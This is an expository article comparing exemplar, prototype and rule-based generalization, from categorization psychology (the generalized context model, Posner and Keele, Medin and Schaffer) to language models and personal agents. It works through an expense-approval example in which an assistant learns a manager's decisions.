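# Exemplar-based and abstracted generalization in agents that learn from human behaviour

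## Two ways to go from examples to new cases

An agent that learns from human behaviour works from a limited set of demonstrations, which are recorded cases of what a person did or chose in some situation. When it meets a situation that nobody demonstrated, it can compare the new case with individual past ones (exemplar-based generalization) or apply a summary or rule drawn from the past cases without consulting the cases themselves (abstracted generalization). Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about which of these people do. The same question now arises for software that acts on people's behalf, and the answer affects how well anyone can predict what the software will do and whether it keeps to what the person cared about.

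An assistant that handles expense claims for a manager might have six past claims on record. The manager approved four without question. Three were small sums to familiar suppliers (a taxi fare, a train ticket and a client lunch), and the fourth was a large deposit on a trade fair stand, paid to a firm the company had never used. She queried the other two, a laptop and a set of office chairs, which were both large purchases from unfamiliar suppliers. All four approved claims also came from the sales team and had receipts, while both queried claims came from the warehouse and had none. The sales team now submits a large claim, without a receipt, for hiring a hall from an unfamiliar supplier for a product launch.

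A learner that compares the hall with past cases finds one very close match, the trade-fair stand, which has the same sort of purpose, size, supplier and team and differs only in having a receipt. This learner therefore approves the hall. A learner that works from typical cases doesn't have the trade-fair stand to compare it with. Its typical approved claim is a small travel or meal expense from sales, with a familiar supplier and a receipt. Its typical queried claim is a large equipment purchase from the warehouse, with an unfamiliar supplier and no receipt. The hall has more in common with the typical queried claim, so this learner queries it. A learner with the rule "approve if there is a receipt" checks only for a receipt and also queries the hall. These last two learners would disagree about a sales-team taxi fare with no receipt. The typical-case learner would approve it because everything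 else about the claim is ordinary, while the rule learner would query it.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of roughly this kind. It predicts whether a user would let an AI agent share a given piece of personal data, using that user's earlier decisions and those of similar users. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall and 66.9% without any history of the user's own decisions. A history of one to four queries raised the lower figure by 10.8%.

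The vocabulary comes from research on categorization. An *exemplar* is an individual remembered example. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, point out that the neighbour's dog might count as a single exemplar of "dog", or each encounter with it might. A *prototype* is the average or most typical member of a category, and new cases are compared with it alone. A *rule* uses the few features that suffice to explain the examples and leaves out the rest. *Similarity* is the vaguest of these terms. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, could draw only three conditions from common intuitions about it: it depends on shared properties, comes in degrees, and is greatest when two things are identical. An exemplar-based learner judges similarity over most or all of a case's features. A prototype learner also judges by similarity, but it no longer consults the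 examples, so prototypes belong with rules under abstracted generalization.

The debate began with how people categorize things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science starts its history with Plato and Aristotle, for whom a thing either belonged to a category or did not. Early laboratory work kept this view. In 1956, Bruner and colleagues had people look for rules such as "all red triangles". In 1968, Posner and Keele tested whether people abstract the centre of a category, using dot patterns that were distortions of a prototype not shown during training. Rosch extended the idea to everyday categories like birds and furniture in the 1970s. In 1978, Medin and Schaffer proposed that people might rely only on stored instances, without a summary. Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 gave that proposal a general mathematical form, in which the summed similarity to stored examples determines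 the probability of each response.

### The examples do not fix the answer

In the expense record, the claims with receipts are exactly the claims from the sales team. "Approve if there is a receipt" and "approve if it comes from sales" therefore both explain all six decisions, but they give different answers for the hall. Studying the six claims harder will not show which rule is right, and neither will a hundred more claims like them. Only a claim that has one feature without the other could show that.

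Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, uses a game in which the learner sees a few numbers that satisfy a hidden concept and has to say which other numbers do. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit the obvious concept, "powers of two", but they also fit "even numbers" and "powers of two, except 32". The philosopher Saul Kripke took the point further. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past uses of "plus" are consistent with both addition and "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that a model's success on a finite set of test cases does not establish that it has acquired the rule, even when the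 test cases lie outside the range of its training.

It is fair to object that nobody seriously entertains quus. Kripke's argument concerns what *justifies* an extension and does not show that learners will in fact extend their examples badly. A learner chooses among the possible extensions using a preference it already has, such as one for simple rules or for one feature over another when both predict the examples equally well (a feature bias). Whoever supplies the examples can also narrow the choice. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested this with completion tasks such as pairing a country with a sport. With the same number of examples in the prompt, it reports higher accuracy when the examples pinned down one rule than when several plausible rules could explain them, and the difference generally grew with the number of examples.

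Ordinary human behaviour rarely provides such well-chosen examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Bother Me Again?* that people seldom state how they want an assistant to behave, and instead show it in scattered reactions to what the assistant does. Someone who is happy for it to act alone on work tasks may still want to be asked before it sends a message to family, but their reactions at work don't show where that preference stops applying. When Li and colleagues tested personal agents on simulated users, agents that kept their memory in files chose better settings than agents with no memory, but they also applied preferences in contexts where they did not hold.

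### Storage and use

Artificial systems can store what they learn in several places. A parametric model stores it in its weights, a fixed-size set of numbers, and in-weights learning changes those numbers during training or fine-tuning. A language model can also learn from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. A retrieval-augmented model looks up stored records similar to the current case and uses them to produce its answer.

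A single product can combine both approaches. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches a user's screen and decides when to offer help. Before each decision, it retrieves its most recent observations and the most relevant general statements it has inferred about the user. Shao and colleagues built two versions that learn from the user's reactions to its offers. One distils this feedback into a short list of behavioural rules in the prompt, and the other uses it to train a small set of added weights. Text outside the weights can therefore hold individual cases, summaries or rules.

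Whether a system stores a list of cases or only weights does not determine whether it generalizes from exemplars or from abstractions, because a system can use the same stored information in different ways. Hahn and Chater give the example of someone who has stored the information that monkeys like bananas. On meeting a monkey, this person can apply the information as a rule and conclude that the monkey likes bananas. On meeting a gorilla, they can reason from the same information by similarity and guess that gorillas like bananas too.

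Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a new case must match what is stored. A rule requires a strict, all-or-nothing match to a description more abstract than the case. For example, the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" applies whatever the animal's size or colour. Similarity allows a partial match between two equally specific descriptions. Some kinds of prototype fall in between, because they allow a partial match to an abstraction. Hahn and Chater call strict matching without abstraction a memory bank, which cannot generalize because each entry applies only to its own case. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that AI models asked to state the rule behind a visual puzzle sometimes produce something close to a memory bank, a list with one entry per demonstration, and may still get the test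 item right by coincidence.

A language model given examples in a prompt can copy from the closest one or apply a general rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave language models prompts that defined word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations on made-up words, and asked for the missing combination on a new word. Copying the closest example and applying the definitions gave different answers. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the one that followed the definitions, and three fell between. Size alone did not determine the preference, since a 12-billion-parameter model copied while one with 1.7 billion applied the definitions. All the models received the same kind of prompt, so it is hard to predict how a system will use examples from knowing only that it has them.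 Even the ability to extract a rule from a prompt may depend on the model's weights, since Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the internal machinery for abstract rules was present before any examples were given.

Trained weights can produce behaviour that looks like comparison with cases. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how the language model GPT-J turns made-up adjectives into nouns. The study fitted two models to GPT-J's own training data, one based on rules and one that draws analogies to stored instances, and compared their predictions with GPT-J's answers. The paper concludes in favour of analogy.

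Hahn and Chater would say that GPT-J does not *compare* cases, because a standard trained network keeps no past inputs to compare with new ones. Similar inputs give similar outputs without any comparison, much as similar rocks make similar splashes. Hahn and Chater are just as strict about rules. A motorist stops at a red light because of a rule the motorist knows, whereas Newton's laws only describe how the planets move. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) suspect that the question may not be well posed for weights, because memory for items and knowledge of classes could be two descriptions of one structure. They also show that behaviour can easily mislead. Their simulated learners kept a separate record for each verb and shared nothing between verbs, yet many of them appeared, on a published test, to learn the verb classes first.

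Human behaviour has the same ambiguity. A person who sorts objects by colour alone may be following a rule, or may be comparing them with exemplars while attending only to colour, and Taylor and colleagues warn against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour. Tenenbaum treats rules and similarity as two ends of one continuum. The distinction is still useful, because an experimenter can test whether an agent's answers to new cases follow overall resemblance or a few features. The difference also affects the manager with the expense assistant. Claims about the process inside the agent need further evidence.

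### Predictability and value-faithfulness

Both ways of generalizing can be judged on predictability and value-faithfulness. *Predictability* is how well an observer who knows the examples or the training can predict the agent's behaviour in new cases. *Value-faithfulness* is how closely that behaviour follows the value that explains the demonstrations, rather than features that merely accompanied it.

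An agent can be predictable and still make decisions that the person it learned from would not. Suppose the manager cares about receipts because she has to account for the money to an auditor, and has never considered which team a claim comes from. If an assistant follows the rule "approve if it comes from sales", anyone who knows the rule can forecast every decision. But the assistant will approve every undocumented claim from sales and query every properly documented one from the warehouse.

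*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A prompt contains three solved problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of 8. An observer who knows that the model does this can confidently predict the wrong answer, but it can be hard to tell whether a model does this. One model in the study got 81% of such problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens of text, none at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion, while its standard benchmark scores appeared stable.

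An agent could also be faithful but hard to predict. An expense assistant that compares each new claim with thousands of old ones might respect the manager's concern nearly every time, yet an observer might be unable to predict its next decision without redoing the comparison.

The yardsticks also require different evidence. To measure predictability, an observer writes down forecasts and checks them against what the agent does. To measure value-faithfulness, the observer has to know why the person acted, and the expense record contains nothing about an auditor. Good values in the examples also don't guarantee good values in the behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that training on data that encodes some values can generalize to behaviour that encodes others.

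## Formal models and what they predict for a new case

To compare the hall with past claims, an assistant has to know how much weight to give a difference in price relative to a difference in supplier, and how quickly a past claim's influence should fall as its similarity to the hall decreases. Mathematical models of categorization express both as numbers. Changing one of these numbers can switch the answer from "approve" to "ask the manager first", even when the claims in memory stay the same.

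### The generalized context model

In *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization*, Wills and Pothos (2012) call Nosofsky's generalized context model (GCM) the most influential formal model in the field. The GCM treats each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. In laboratory work, researchers usually derive the positions from people's ratings of how alike two items are or from how often people mistake one item for another. The model then computes its answer in four steps.

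It starts with the distance between the new case x and a stored example e. For two features, this is

d(x, e) = w₁|x₁ − e₁| + w₂|x₂ − e₂|

and each further feature adds a term. The *attention weights* w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts. A weight of zero removes the feature from the comparison. This way of measuring is called city-block distance, because it adds up the legs of a walk along a street grid. Wills and Pothos explain that modellers use it when people can attend to the features separately. For features that people find hard to pull apart, such as the hue and saturation of a colour, they use ordinary straight-line distance.

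The second step turns distance into similarity:

s(x, e) = exp(−c · d(x, e))

Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards zero as distance grows. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued for this exponential shape after finding it in many datasets on how people and animals extend a learned response to new stimuli. The number c is the *sensitivity*. Raising it makes similarity drop more steeply, which reduces the influence of distant examples until only the closest ones matter.

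Next, the model adds up the similarities within each category. S(approve) is the new case's total similarity to all the approved claims, and S(ask) is its total similarity to all the queried ones. The last step compares the totals:

P(approve) = S(approve) / (S(approve) + S(ask))

Modellers often add further settings. They may raise both totals to a power γ before comparing them, which makes the model's choices more decisive. They may also give more weight to examples the learner remembers better, or add a general bias towards one response.

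### Prototypes and rules in the same notation

A prototype model replaces each category's examples with their average, p. It then computes

P(approve) = s(x, p(approve)) / (s(x, p(approve)) + s(x, p(ask)))

Wills and Pothos point out that the most influential recent prototype model uses the same similarity and decision equations as the GCM. The two models differ only in what they compare the new case with, so any difference between their predictions comes from averaging examples into a prototype.

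In this notation, a rule is a boundary in the space. "Ask first if the sum is over 400 dollars" divides the space in two along one dimension, regardless of all the others. The rule's outcome depends only on which side of the boundary a claim is on, however far away it lies. Human choices rarely switch so sharply, so psychologists' rule models usually add noise to either a person's perception of the feature or the position of the boundary.

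### Seven claims and a hall

Suppose the assistant records two things about each claim: the sum, in hundreds of dollars, and the unfamiliarity of the supplier, on a scale from 1 to 10. It ignores teams, receipts and purposes. The hall then lies at (8, 7.5). The manager's six earlier decisions are on record, plus a more recent one in which she queried a projector. With both attention weights set to 1, the GCM gives these values:

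| Past claim | Position | Decision | Distance from the hall | Similarity, c = 2 | Similarity, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi fare | (1, 1) | approved | 13.5 | 0.0000 | 0.001 |
| Train ticket | (2, 1) | approved | 12.5 | 0.0000 | 0.002 |
| Client lunch | (1, 2) | approved | 12.5 | 0.0000 | 0.002 |
| Trade-fair stand | (8, 8) | approved | 0.5 | 0.3679 | 0.779 |
| Laptop | (7, 7) | queried | 1.5 | 0.0498 | 0.472 |
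| Office chairs | (8, 6) | queried | 1.5 | 0.0498 | 0.472 |
| Projector | (6, 8) | queried | 2.5 | 0.0067 | 0.287 |

At c = 2, the approved claims total 0.3679 and the queried ones 0.1063, so the probability of approving the hall is 0.3679 / 0.4742, or 0.78. At c = 0.5, the totals are 0.784 and 1.231, and the probability is 0.39.

The prototype model contradicts the first of these answers and gives a far more extreme probability than the second. The hall is 9.5 away from the average approved claim, at (3, 3), and 1.5 away from the average queried claim, at (7, 7). The probability of approval is therefore 0.018 at c = 0.5 and about one in nine million at c = 2.

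The exemplar model's probability of approving the hall depends almost entirely on one past decision. Without the trade-fair stand, the GCM's probability of approval falls from 0.78 to less than one in a billion at c = 2, and from 0.39 to 0.004 at c = 0.5. The same deletion changes the prototype model's probability much less, from 0.018 to 0.003 at c = 0.5. Whether the exemplar model should rely so heavily on the stand depends on why the manager approved it. She may think that trade fairs and launches are worth the risk of an unknown supplier, which would make the stand the right precedent, or she may have approved it by mistake. The models can't distinguish these cases, because the stand has the same coordinates in both.

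The probability of approval also falls and then rises as c increases, a pattern the two values alone do not show. As c approaches zero, all seven similarities approach 1, and the probability approaches four sevenths because the record contains four approvals and three queries. As c increases, the probability drops below one half, then rises above it again at about c = 0.88 and approaches 1. An observer who had memorized all seven claims therefore could not predict the decision without knowing c.

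One way to choose c is to hide each claim in turn, predict it from the other six, and keep the value that predicts best. At both c = 2 and c = 0.5, the model gets six claims right and misses the stand, so counting correct predictions gives a tie. A score that also penalizes confident mistakes favours 0.5, because at c = 2 the model is almost certain that the manager would query the stand. The model's prediction for the hall therefore depends on the scoring method.

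Attention weights can reverse the answer too. If all the attention goes to price and c stays at 2 (with weights of 2 and 0, to keep the total the same), the probability of approval is 0.50, because the hall, the approved stand and the queried chairs all cost the same. If all of it goes to the supplier, the probability is 0.33. The choice of units also acts as an attention weight. If the assistant recorded prices in single dollars, every price difference would be a hundred times larger, and the supplier would matter little except between claims of the same price.

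The rule "ask first if the sum is over 400 dollars" matches six of the seven decisions but gets the stand wrong. Adding either "unless the two scores add up to 15 or more" or "unless both scores are at least 8" makes it fit all seven. The hall's scores add up to 15.5, but its supplier scores only 7.5, so the agent would approve the hall under the first exception but not the second. Rules have no advantage here in settling what the examples leave open, but anyone who can read a rule can work out the decision without the record or a calculator.

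An exemplar model can also behave like the other models. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that a single exemplar model could account for many findings that other researchers had attributed to rules or prototypes. Their explanation is that similarity varies with attention to the features and with sensitivity. In the expense record, a GCM that attends only to price behaves much like the 400-dollar rule for claims of up to about 700 dollars, so a tester who tried only those claims would conclude that it follows a rule. Its predictions become uncertain only near 800 dollars, where the manager's own decisions conflict.

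### Two ways to estimate a distribution

Statistics offers another way to see what the models assume. To decide whether a claim is the sort the manager approves, a learner needs to know how often approved claims look like this one, how often queried claims do, and how common each decision is. Bayes' rule combines these:

P(approve | x) ∝ P(x | approve) × P(approve)

The hard part is estimating P(x | approve), the distribution of approved claims across the space, from a sample. This is called density estimation. *Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995) showed that prototype and exemplar models correspond to its two main forms.

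Prototype models are *parametric* estimators. They assume that the distribution has a known shape, such as a single hump around a centre, and use the examples only to find the centre. Most exemplar models are *nonparametric*. They place a small hump on every example and add the humps together, a standard technique called kernel density estimation. Sensitivity sets the width of the humps. Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007) note in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* that the nonparametric method is more flexible but needs more data. The GCM also accounts for how common each decision is. It sums similarities without averaging them, so a category with twice as many examples starts with twice the weight.

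According to Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, exemplar models predict close to the best possible performance in most applications. They attribute the agreement between an estimated classifier and an ideal one to *consistency*, which means that the estimate converges on the true distribution as examples accumulate. Seven expense claims are far too few for consistency to help, so the learner's predictions depend mostly on what it assumes in advance.

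Briscoe and Feldman (2006), in *Conceptual Complexity and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, describe the choice between prototype and exemplar models as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A prototype model has high *bias* because it represents every category by one centre and so misses any structure that doesn't fit. An exemplar model has high *variance* because it can fit any pattern, including accidents of the particular sample. Briscoe and Feldman trained both on categories made of one to five separate clusters. With two clusters, the prototype falls between them, where there are few members. The point (3, 3) in the expense record is in such a region, since three approved claims lie below it and the fourth lies far above. As the number of clusters grew, the exemplar model's performance declined much less than the prototype model's. Neither model is best everywhere, because the right balance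 depends on how much of the irregularity in the examples is real, which the learner cannot know beforehand.

### Kernel machines and the problem of fitting everything

For two categories, the GCM's choice rule is equivalent to

P(approve) = logistic(ln S(approve) − ln S(ask))

where the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. This makes the model a close relative of *kernel logistic regression*, a standard method in machine learning. That method also measures the new case's similarity to every stored example, but it multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and puts the total straight into the logistic function, without taking logarithms. ALCOVE, a neural network version of the GCM, works in this way.

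If the weights are +1 for approved claims and −1 for queried ones, the two formulas always make the same answer more likely, but their probabilities can differ sharply. At c = 2, the hall gets 0.78 from the GCM and 0.57 from the kernel method. Now consider a claim for a venue that costs 2,000 dollars, from a supplier as unfamiliar as the trade-fair firm. At (20, 8), this claim is so far from everything in the record that its similarity to every past claim is practically zero. The kernel method returns 0.50. The GCM returns 0.95 because it depends only on the ratio of the totals, and the trade-fair stand is the nearest of several very distant claims. It would give the same probability to a second stand identical to the first. The kernel method's 0.50 is more useful for an assistant that should ask when it has no relevant experience.

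Learning the weights carries its own risk, because with one adjustable weight per example the method can reproduce any set of decisions perfectly. Suppose the manager approved one claim and queried another almost identical to it, with a similarity of 0.99. To give the first an output of +1 and the second −1, the weights have to be 100 and −100. The learner has then in effect memorized a contradiction, and such large weights make its output vary wildly for other similar claims.

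The usual remedy is *regularization*, which penalizes large weights. The method may then make a few errors on the examples, but it behaves more smoothly between them. Kernel methods compare new cases with stored ones, and they have classified handwritten digits and other real data very well. This is a good answer to critics of exemplar theories, who long objected that remembering cases is not the same as generalizing from them. But the similarity measure and the penalty both have to suit the problem. Together they amount to assumptions about the category, just as a prototype does, though they are harder to interpret.

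### Between one average and every case

A category can also have several prototypes. The *varying abstraction model*, described by Griffiths and colleagues, divides each category's examples into clusters, averages each cluster and sums the new case's similarity to the averages. It is the prototype model when each category has one cluster and the GCM when each example has its own. The four approved claims can be clustered in 15 ways and the three queried ones in five, so this record allows 75 possible models. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, applied the approach to thirty published data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare the two extremes.

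The most natural clustering keeps the stand by itself, averages the three small approved claims, and averages the three queried ones. The hall is then 0.5 from the stand and 1.5 from the queried average, and the probability of approval is 0.88 at c = 2 and 0.62 at c = 0.5. At the lower sensitivity, this reverses the GCM's result, which gave asking first the higher probability, because the three queried claims are now one average that counts no more than the single stand. If each cluster instead counts in proportion to its members, as in the statistical version of the idea, the probabilities fall to 0.71 and 0.36. A summary therefore has to include the number of cases it covers. Otherwise "she queries big purchases from strangers", which covers three decisions, appears to carry the same weight as the single decision "she approved a trade-fair stand".

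Love, Medin and Gureckis, in *SUSTAIN*, address how many clusters to form. They propose a network that starts with a simple structure and adds a cluster after a surprising event, such as learning that a bat is a mammal and not a bird. The new cluster can later develop into a prototype or something like a rule. In the expense record, the approval of the stand would be the surprising event. The first such approval would get its own cluster, and later trade-fair expenses could join it.

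Griffiths and colleagues answer the same question with probabilities, using a statistical model called the hierarchical Dirichlet process. When a category already contains n examples, the next one starts a new cluster with prior probability α / (n + α), and joins an existing cluster with prior probability proportional to that cluster's size. If α is 1 and the three small approved claims form one cluster, the stand has a one in four prior chance of starting its own. The model combines this prior with how well each cluster predicts the claim's features. A cluster of small payments to familiar firms predicts an 800-dollar deposit very badly, so the stand would very probably get its own cluster. Each category keeps a single prototype as α approaches zero, and every example becomes its own cluster as α grows without limit. In a simulation of a published experiment with exceptions, the model began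 with one cluster per category and later split off the exception.

A second number, γ (unrelated to the GCM's γ), controls whether different categories can share a cluster. Sharing could change the outcome for the hall considerably. If the stand joined the laptop, chairs and projector in a cluster of large purchases from unfamiliar suppliers, the hall would belong to a group in which the manager had approved one claim in four, and the assistant would probably ask first.

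These models pick one level of detail for each part of a category. The system in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) keeps several levels at once. It arranges concepts in a tree, from broad to narrow, and each concept stores the distribution of features among the examples below it. For each new example, the system can place it in an existing concept, create a new concept, merge two or split one, and it chooses the option that makes the concepts most informative about the features. It predicts by combining up to 100 concepts, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. A forecast about the hall could then draw on "expenses", "large expenses" and "events" together. MacLellan and colleagues found that the system explained the results of several classic experiments at least as well as the hierarchical Dirichlet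 process and the context model, the GCM's predecessor.

The added complexity of adaptive models may not always be justified. Zubek and Kuncheva's *Abstraction and Generalization* compared four such models with the prototype and exemplar extremes on three artificial and three natural sets of categories. The varying abstraction model did well on categories that needed different amounts of abstraction, but so did a plain exemplar model with its sensitivity adjusted to the problem. Changing how far each example's influence extends can evidently achieve much of the same effect as merging examples.

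A trained neural network can also contain prototypes. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, used networks that learn without labels to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. They built into some of the networks the assumption that the codes cluster around a set of prototypes, which training could adjust. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 20 prototypes were enough for each of the ten digits to get at least one, though the network was not given the number of digits. The assumption could improve later classification, by an amount that depended on how complicated the boundaries between the classes were. Such a network stores its prototypes as weights, so it is parametric in the storage sense even with hundreds of prototypes per data set.

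### Attention in language models

Most current language models use the transformer architecture, whose central operation closely resembles the GCM. For each position in the text, the network computes a vector called a query. For each position it can look back at, it computes a key and a value. The output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ pᵢ vᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / τ)

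Here q · kᵢ is the dot product of the query with key i, and τ is a scaling constant. If all the keys have the same length, the formula is equivalent to weighting each value by a similarity that falls off with the squared distance between query and key. If each value is 1 for an approved claim and 0 for a queried one, the output is the GCM's probability of approval, with a slightly different distance measure and 1/τ as the sensitivity.

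The word "attention" means different things in the GCM and in a transformer. The GCM's attention weights apply to *features* and determine what counts as similar, while a transformer's apply to *stored items* and correspond to the GCM's relative similarities. The transformer's counterpart to the GCM's attention weights is in the learned matrices that produce the queries and keys, since these matrices determine which features affect the match.

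The equation shows that a language model with past claims in its prompt has the mechanism needed for exemplar-based generalization, but not that the model uses it that way. A transformer has many attention operations in each of its many layers. Most of them compare fragments of text rather than whole cases, and further computation transforms their output. The same operation could just as well retrieve a written rule from the prompt, or collect evidence from which later layers work out a rule.

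### Why an average cannot leave the range of its examples

So far the assistant has chosen between two responses, but sometimes it has to respond with a number. Suppose the manager has approved $60 for a dinner for two, $120 for four and $180 for six, and the sales team now wants to take ten people out.

An exemplar model that averages past amounts by similarity gives

y = Σ pᵢ yᵢ

where each pᵢ is zero or more and they all add up to 1. Whatever the similarities are, this average can't be below the smallest stored amount or above the largest. With c = 1, the three past dinners are 8, 6 and 4 people away from the new one, and the estimate is 171 dollars. For a party of 100, it is still 171. Once a party is larger than six, each extra guest adds the same distance to all three examples, so their relative weights never change. A line through the three points gives 30 dollars a head, which comes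 to 300 dollars for ten people and 3,000 for 100.

The line is clearly better for a party of ten. It is less clear that an assistant should approve 3,000 dollars based on three small dinners, and the average at least fails predictably. People do extend trends beyond the examples, within limits that experiments have measured. Adding more dinners for two, four and six to an agent's memory won't help an averaging model with a party of ten. The agent needs a larger dinner on record, or some way to learn how cost depends on the number of guests. A full transformer doesn't have this limit, because the layers after an attention operation can turn an average into a value outside the range of the examples.

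### Trained networks as kernel machines

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 2020 that this theory also applies to networks that store no cases. According to his result, every model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, is approximately a kernel machine whose stored examples are its training data.

The derivation follows how each example changes the answer for some new case x. When training reduces the error on an example e, it moves the weights in a direction that depends on e. The same move changes the network's output for x, and by how much depends on the overlap between two lists of numbers, one describing how each weight affects the output for e and the other describing how each weight affects the output for x. If the lists have nothing in common, learning from e leaves the answer for x alone. Adding up these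 effects over the whole of training gives

final output(x) = initial output(x) + Σ a(e) · K(x, e)

where K(x, e) is the overlap accumulated along the way and a(e) reflects how large the error on e was. Written like this, the network's answer is a sum over its training examples, each weighted by a kind of similarity to the new case.

The result is weaker evidence for exemplar-based generalization than it sounds. The formula is exact only for vanishingly small training steps. The coefficients a(e) vary with the new case, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient per example. K depends on the entire course of training, so finding out what the network treats as similar requires retracing that course.

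A more serious problem is that the result covers every model trained in this way, including one that has learned a strict rule, such as a straight line fitted to the dinners by gradient descent. For that line, K is the product of the two party sizes plus one, so it is 61 between the dinner for ten and the dinner for six, and 21 between the dinner for ten and the dinner for two. K keeps growing as the new party gets larger, whereas similarity in the GCM fades with distance. This growth is why the line can make predictions outside the range of its examples. Because the formula fits exemplar-like and rule-like models equally well, it can't be used to determine which kind a model is. It also doesn't refute Hahn and Chater's point that a trained network compares nothing with past inputs when it answers.

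### Why rare cases may have to be memorized

Large networks often memorize oddities such as the trade-fair stand, including training examples with wrong labels. If the weights held only a summary, training should average these out. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman offered a reason why a learner may need to memorize such examples to be accurate.

Feldman counts an example as memorized when including it in the training data makes the learner much more likely to get that example right. By this measure, the GCM at c = 2 memorizes the stand, because its probability of repeating the manager's decision on that claim is 0.95 with the stand in its record and practically zero without it. The prototype model doesn't memorize the stand, since it predicts asking first in both cases. Memorizing a case in this sense does not guarantee repeating the decision. At c = 0.5, having the stand in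 the record raises the GCM's probability of approving an identical claim from 0.004 to 0.48, which is a very large effect, but asking first remains slightly more likely.

Feldman's argument concerns data with a *long tail*, in which a few kinds of case are common and many are rare. Suppose 100 kinds of expense appear exactly once each in a record of 1,000 claims. If each kind makes up about one claim in a thousand, together they make up about a tenth of future claims. A learner that dismisses every one-off as noise will handle that tenth by the general pattern, and will be wrong wherever a kind departs from it. Some of the one-offs are noise, and the learner can't tell which from a single example. But memorizing noise causes few errors, because similar cases rarely come up again, while ignoring the only example of a real kind can cause an error every time that kind returns. The learner with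 the best average accuracy therefore memorizes all the one-offs.

The argument holds only if one example of a rare kind is a good guide to the rest of that kind, and the rare kinds together are common enough to matter. When nearly all the one-off examples are accidents, memorizing them doesn't help.

It also measures success by average accuracy on cases from the same source as the training data. A manager may care more about one bad 5,000-dollar approval than about fifty unnecessary questions, and then the harm from memorizing an outlier is no longer small. Accuracy at repeating her decisions also doesn't distinguish a deliberate exception from a mistake. If she approved the trade-fair stand by mistake, a learner that memorizes the decision becomes far more likely to approve the next stand, and also the hall if its sensitivity is high enough.

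## Experiments on how people learn categories

People learning a new category often put an exception in the wrong group repeatedly, even when they are corrected each time. They usually begin to get it right after several hundred trials. Psychologists disagree about why. People may start with a prototype and memorize individual examples later, or they may use remembered examples throughout and get better at telling them apart. In the expense record, the trade-fair stand is such an exception. If a new assistant learned as people do, it might query the next stand in its first month and approve an identical one in its sixth, even though the manager's wishes had not changed.

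### Dot patterns and the 5-4 categories

In their 1968 experiments, Posner and Keele made each prototype by placing nine dots at random, then made distortions of it by shifting the dots. Participants learned to sort four distortions of each of three prototypes without seeing the prototypes themselves. On a later test, they sorted the prototypes about as well as the patterns they had practised, and better than new distortions. They appeared to have averaged the examples.

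A learner that stores only the examples can produce the same result. Suppose the four training patterns each lie one unit from the prototype in unrelated directions, so any two are about 1.41 units apart. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the summed similarity to the four stored patterns is 2.43 for the prototype, 2.48 for a practised pattern and 1.97 for a new distortion one unit from the prototype. If the other categories are equally far from all of these, the exemplar model predicts what Posner and Keele found. The prototype scores nearly as high as a practised pattern because it is fairly close to all four stored patterns, while a practised pattern matches one exactly but is farther from the other three.

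Posner and Keele also found, in 1970, that people forgot the practised patterns faster than the prototype. Exemplar models can explain this too, since forgetting may lower sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 1, the practised pattern scores 1.73 and the prototype 1.47, but at 0.5 the difference almost disappears.

Medin and Schaffer therefore needed categories for which the theories made different predictions. In 1978 they published a design with five items in one category and four in the other, now known as the 5-4 structure. The items were geometric figures in one experiment and drawn faces in another. Each item had four features, and each feature had two versions, written here as 1 and 0.

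| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

A's prototype is 1111 and B's is 0000. Item 1110 matches A's prototype on every feature that 1010 does, plus one more, so a prototype model can't predict that 1010 will be the easier item, however a person divides attention among the features.

An exemplar model can predict that 1010 is easier to classify than 1110, because 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 is one feature away from one member of A and two of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar model gives a 71% chance of classifying 1110 correctly and an 85% chance for 1010. The prototype model gives 92% for 1110 and 50% for 1010. People made fewer errors on 1010, and many psychologists took this as strong evidence for exemplar models.

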